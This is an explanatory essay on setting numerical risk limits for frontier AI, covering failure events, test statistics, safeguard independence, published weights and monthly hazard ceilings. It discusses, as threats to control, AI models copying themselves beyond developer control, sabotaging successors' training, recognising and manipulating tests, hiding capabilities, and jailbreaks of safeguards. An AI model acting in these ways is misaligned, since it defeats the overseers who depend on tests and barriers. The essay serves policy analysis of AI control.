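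An unreliable limit can still be useful if someone sets it early. Koessler and colleagues point out that setting a limit early makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable after all. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to set the limit, because the choice involves weighing harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a stricter scheme by Siméon Campos and colleagues (2025). In that scheme, a company first states its tolerance as a probability and severity of harm per unit of time. It then pairs a measure of danger, such as a score on a hacking test, with a measure of protection, such as the success rate of attempts to trick the model. If the hacking score passes its threshold, the company must get that success rate below, say, 1%. If it can't, it must pause. The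 company must also show why meeting these thresholds would keep the risk within its tolerance, and none of the 12 companies had done so convincingly.

Researchers at Oxford have proposed quantitative risk tiers to make capability thresholds less arbitrary. A group at Berkeley has proposed thresholds for intolerable risk that also cover deception, discrimination and economic harm. Ziosi and colleagues note that such harms are hard to translate into the terms of risk management. These harms, like unemployment, may involve no single failure event.

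Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds for all companies. For cyberattacks, they calculate the expected annual harm with and without AI, much as in the ransomware model, and take the difference as the extra harm from AI. They multiply this by a factor for the type of release, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights. If a model would cause $2 billion of extra harm a year with public access, a factor of 0.2 for vetted customers gives $400 million, and a factor of 3 for published weights gives $6 billion. The model would therefore meet a limit of $1 billion a year if only vetted customers could use it, but exceed the limit with public access or published weights.

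They present their inputs as illustrations and say that the calculation does not determine release decisions. The method also works best where losses are already common, so it is hardest to use for the dangers that worry people most. Cybercrime causes an estimated damage of roughly $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure. For AI that automates AI research, they abandoned expected harm and based the threshold on how fast AI is improving.

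### Infinite severity and "reasonably practicable"

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would "appear to be infinite" in an ordinary risk assessment. Any limit on expected harm would then forbid the release, however small the probability, which is the zero-limit problem again.

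Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. The rule lets a developer omit a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. No finite cost is grossly disproportionate if the safeguard prevents even a tiny chance of an infinite loss, so the developer could never stop adding safeguards. To apply the rule, someone has to give the catastrophe a finite value or choose a probability below which no more safeguards are necessary, and the second option amounts to a limit on probability alone.

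### How could a regulator build the limit?

The regulator would first define a failure event that comes before the unbounded harm, as the European rule for Mars defines failure as the escape of a particle. The event could be that an AI model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control and keeps running there for a day. Investigators could establish whether this had happened without agreeing on how bad the consequences might be.

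The choice of event matters a great deal. If the regulator had chosen any break-in by an AI agent to an outside system, the incidents of 2026 would already have exceeded almost any limit, although none of them led to a catastrophe. The permanent loss of human control would be closer to the harm, but there would be no data on it. Some routes to catastrophe also don't involve self-copying. Anthropic, for instance, worries about models that interfere with the training of their successors inside the company. A regulator would need a separate failure event for each such route and would have to divide the overall limit among the events.

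Next, the regulator sets a yearly ceiling for all models together, say 1 in 10,000. If 20 models are in use at any time and each gets an equal share, the annual limit for one model is 1 in 200,000. A model in use for two years is then allowed a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the failure event during its lifetime.

| Quantity | Invented limit |
|---|---|
| All models, per year | 1 in 10,000 |
| One of 20 models, per year | 1 in 200,000 |
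| One model, over two years of use | 1 in 100,000 |
| One model, per task, if it performs a billion tasks | 1 in 100 trillion |

The figures are consistent, because with 20 models in use for two years each, companies release ten a year, and ten allowances of 1 in 100,000 add up to 1 in 10,000. But if the number of models in use rose to 100, each model's share would fall to a fifth of its previous size, even for models that had already passed, so the regulator would have to reserve part of the ceiling for later models. It might also give larger shares to more beneficial models, but that would bring back the comparison of harms and benefits that a simple limit was meant to avoid.

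The limit of 1 in 10,000 is as much a convention as the limit of one in a million for Martian samples, because nobody knows what share of failure events would lead to a catastrophe.

### What evidence would show that a model meets it?

Suppose a developer gives the model 10,000 test tasks and it never copies itself. By the rule of three, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 per task. A model that failed at that rate would still copy itself 300,000 times in a billion tasks. To show by testing alone that the rate is below 1 in 100 trillion, the developer would need 300 trillion tests without a failure.

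Showing that a model meets a limit of 1 in 100,000 per lifetime requires about 300,000 lifetimes of use without a catastrophe, whether a lifetime is a thousand tasks or a billion. No developer can accumulate that much use for a product that it replaces after two years.

Safeguards that work separately could close the gap. Suppose tests show that the model tries to copy itself in fewer than 3 in 10,000 tasks. Three barriers are in place to block copying, and each has stopped 10,000 test attempts without a failure, so each fails less than 3 times in 10,000. If the barriers fail independently, the developer can multiply the four figures to get about 0.8 in 100 trillion per task, which is just inside the limit, after only 40,000 tests.

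But the calculation depends on the barriers failing independently, as similar calculations did for the pumps and generators in nuclear plants. If a shared weakness let one attempt in a million past all three barriers, a billion tasks would produce 0.3 failure events on average, with a 26% chance of at least one. Testing each barrier 10,000 times would probably not reveal the weakness.

A capable model may itself be the shared cause of the barriers' failure. Unlike a flood, an AI agent can search for a route past every barrier, and it may behave well in tests because it has recognised them. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment. This is a better check than a fixed set of tasks, but it still provides little evidence about a model that hides what it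 can do.

The developer also has to allow for a mistake in the safety case. If the safety case has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, the model can meet a limit of 1 in 100,000 only if the failure event would have less than a 1% chance of happening when that flaw is present. This may be easy to believe of a weak model, because it lacks the skill to copy itself, but for a strong model the developer would need barriers that work even if the developer's theory of the model's behaviour is wrong.

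A regulator could ask for upper bounds on the probability of each step, evidence about shared causes, and an independent team that tries to defeat the barriers. A regulator that insisted on statistical proof would have to refuse every model able to copy itself. If it accepted a well-argued estimate instead, its decision would rest mainly on the argument, and the figure of 1 in 100,000 would make the decision look more precise than it was. The limit is more useful earlier, when engineers decide how many barriers to build and how independent they must be.

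### Published weights cannot be recalled

The two-year lifetime depends on the developer being able to switch the model off. Once a company has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy. At 1 in 200,000 a year, a model that people use for 50 years has a 1 in 4,000 chance of causing the failure event, which is 25 times its allowance. The number of models in use would also keep growing. If companies published ten a year and nobody stopped using them, 200 would be in use after 20 years, with a combined probability of causing the event of 1 in 1,000 a year.

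When a model is published, the regulator could count all of its future risk against the allowance. If the regulator assumed 50 years of use, the annual limit for a published model would be 1 in 5 million. This would at least attribute the risk to the decision to release the model, but it would make it even harder for the developer to show that the model meets the limit. Users can remove a published model's safeguards and connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. The developer therefore can't rely on monitoring or access controls, and has to show that the model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe even after someone has modified it.

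Old models may also become less dangerous. People may stop using them, and defences may improve until a hacking method from 2026 no longer works. This is a reason to use a period shorter than 50 years for some dangers. The reason is weaker for biological weapons, because a city cannot protect its inhabitants from a new virus as quickly as a company can fix its software.

### Harm can happen before release

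A limit that applied only at model release would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, because they were taking part in a test. It also would not cover sabotage by a model that only the developer's employees use, or the theft of a model's weights before release. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know far less about decisions to use models internally than about public releases, although companies often use their most advanced systems internally first.

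One remedy is to divide each model's allowance between training, internal use and public use. With equal shares, the limit for each stage would be about 1 in 300,000, and developers would need permission to begin each stage. OpenAI already reviews safety between stages, so the procedure is feasible even though the probabilities cannot yet be measured. Feakins and colleagues make a related criticism of AI safety cases. They say engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of decisions made throughout its design, and final testing is only part of the argument. On this view, a release threshold comes too late to be the main safeguard.

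### People who misuse a model adapt

For misuse, the probability also depends on how many people want to cause harm and how well their targets defend themselves. A developer controls neither. Nuclear engineers can estimate how often earthquakes happen without controlling them, but attackers, unlike earthquakes, try a different method when one fails. Ten thousand refusals are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a determined attacker. In one public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of current models from several companies. Once one person finds a method that works, thousands of others can copy it.

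The regulator could define the failure event as something more directly tied to the developer's model, such as the model giving someone complete instructions for making a dangerous virus. Nobody would then need to estimate whether the person could follow the instructions, but an attacker's persistence would still affect how soon the model provided them.

The developer would also have to revise its estimate when the threat changes. Stelling and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 companies had little or no commitment to monitor outside changes such as the growing skill of attackers. An estimate of misuse should expire after a few months, or as soon as someone publishes a new way around the safeguards. The developer could then restrict access to a model on its own servers, but not to weights it had already published.

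### Marginal and total risk

Companies often consider a new model's marginal risk, which is the risk it would add to a baseline. The baseline might be the world without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. Both OpenAI's 2025 framework and the Anthropic policy that Stelling and colleagues scored allowed for weaker safeguards if a competitor had already released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

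The argument for such clauses is that refusing to release a model prevents only the harm that its release would add. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This could be true, but a company that wants to keep selling its models has an interest in believing it.

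But small increases can add up to a large total. Suppose the annual probability of the failure event is 1 in 10,000, and a company may release a model if it adds no more than 10% to the current figure. After 20 releases that each add 10%, the probability is nearly seven times as high. After 50, it is about 1.2% a year, even though every company has correctly reported a small increase. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic.

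They compare marginal risk with a European transport rule that requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones. The rule works well for a train that replaces an older train, but badly for an AI model that people use alongside all earlier ones.

A limit on the total avoids this drift, but only if the regulator has authority over every developer. If a company abroad published a model that raised the total to the limit by itself, refusing every domestic release would not make that model safer. A strict limit might also block a model that would reduce the total by helping people to repair software. The regulator therefore needs the marginal risk to judge what a refusal would achieve, and the total to judge whether the combined danger has become too high.

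### Who benefits from a low estimate?

Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. A company can get a low estimate without anyone lying. Suppose the true probability is 1 in 10,000 and the limit is 1 in 100,000. If five analysts produce estimates ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and the company hires the one with the lowest, the model passes even though its risk is ten times the limit.

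Capability thresholds have a similar weakness, because a developer can avoid finding a dangerous ability by testing half-heartedly. One protection is to put the burden of proof on the developer. OpenAI accepted this burden for Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company acted because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level.

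Outside assessors would help if they were independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues describe studies of early AI audits in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, set its scope and might be able to block publication. The remedies they list include a regulator's list of auditors who take turns, shared funding, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

Assessors could also check the parts of an estimate that concern common events. If a developer predicts one attempt at self-copying per million tasks and its records show 50, everyone can see long before a catastrophe that the estimate is wrong. Assessors could not check the chance that all the barriers fail together, which is the number a company has the most freedom to choose.

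The law may discourage companies from setting numerical limits. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and a promise to keep a probability below 1 in 100,000 gives a court something more definite to examine than a promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk. Companies therefore have little reason to volunteer a figure unless regulators require one.

### A ceiling on monthly risk

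The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a limit that applies throughout development. Each leading company could, for example, cause at most a 1% existential risk per month, and outside assessors would judge whether it had stayed within the limit. The economist Li Gan analyzes such a rule mathematically in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan defines the catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI and limits its monthly hazard, the chance that it happens in a given month if it has not happened already.

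A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe. If five companies each stayed exactly at that limit, their combined chance would be 45% a year. The invented ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year for all models is more than 1,000 times stricter than 1% a month for a single company, and the ceiling applies to a less severe event.

Gan separates the hazard of using a model, which builds up every month, from the hazard of training a stronger one, which depends on how much more capable the new model is. A pause in training removes only the training hazard, because people keep using the existing model and it may still cause a catastrophe.

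The paper combines the ceiling with a deadline, because a rival might catch up if the leading company took too long. In its main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and may take at most 12 months longer. Without any protection, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the ceiling, so the company would have to halve it about 5.8 times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so it would need about 17 of the 30 available months. It could therefore meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

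Gan finds that it helps to do the safety research first and follow the original development path later. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, so a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers for work that would have taken half of them a year earlier. It can use the rest for more safety research. If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

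These results illustrate how the quantities combine, but they aren't forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The remaining 8% also shows that a monthly ceiling doesn't by itself make the total probability small. A company that stayed at 1% a month for all 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing a catastrophe. To keep the total below 1%, the ceiling would need to be about 1 in 3,000 a month.

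Enforcing any of these ceilings requires assessors to estimate the hazard itself, which raises the same difficulties as a release limit. Gan compares the ceilings with rules about computing power, which a regulator can observe more directly. In one example from the AI Futures Project, a company would reserve at least 70% of its computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. An inspector could check those shares, though the company might label some capability research as safety research. The rule would not guarantee any particular probability of catastrophe, because the probability would still depend on how well the safety research worked.
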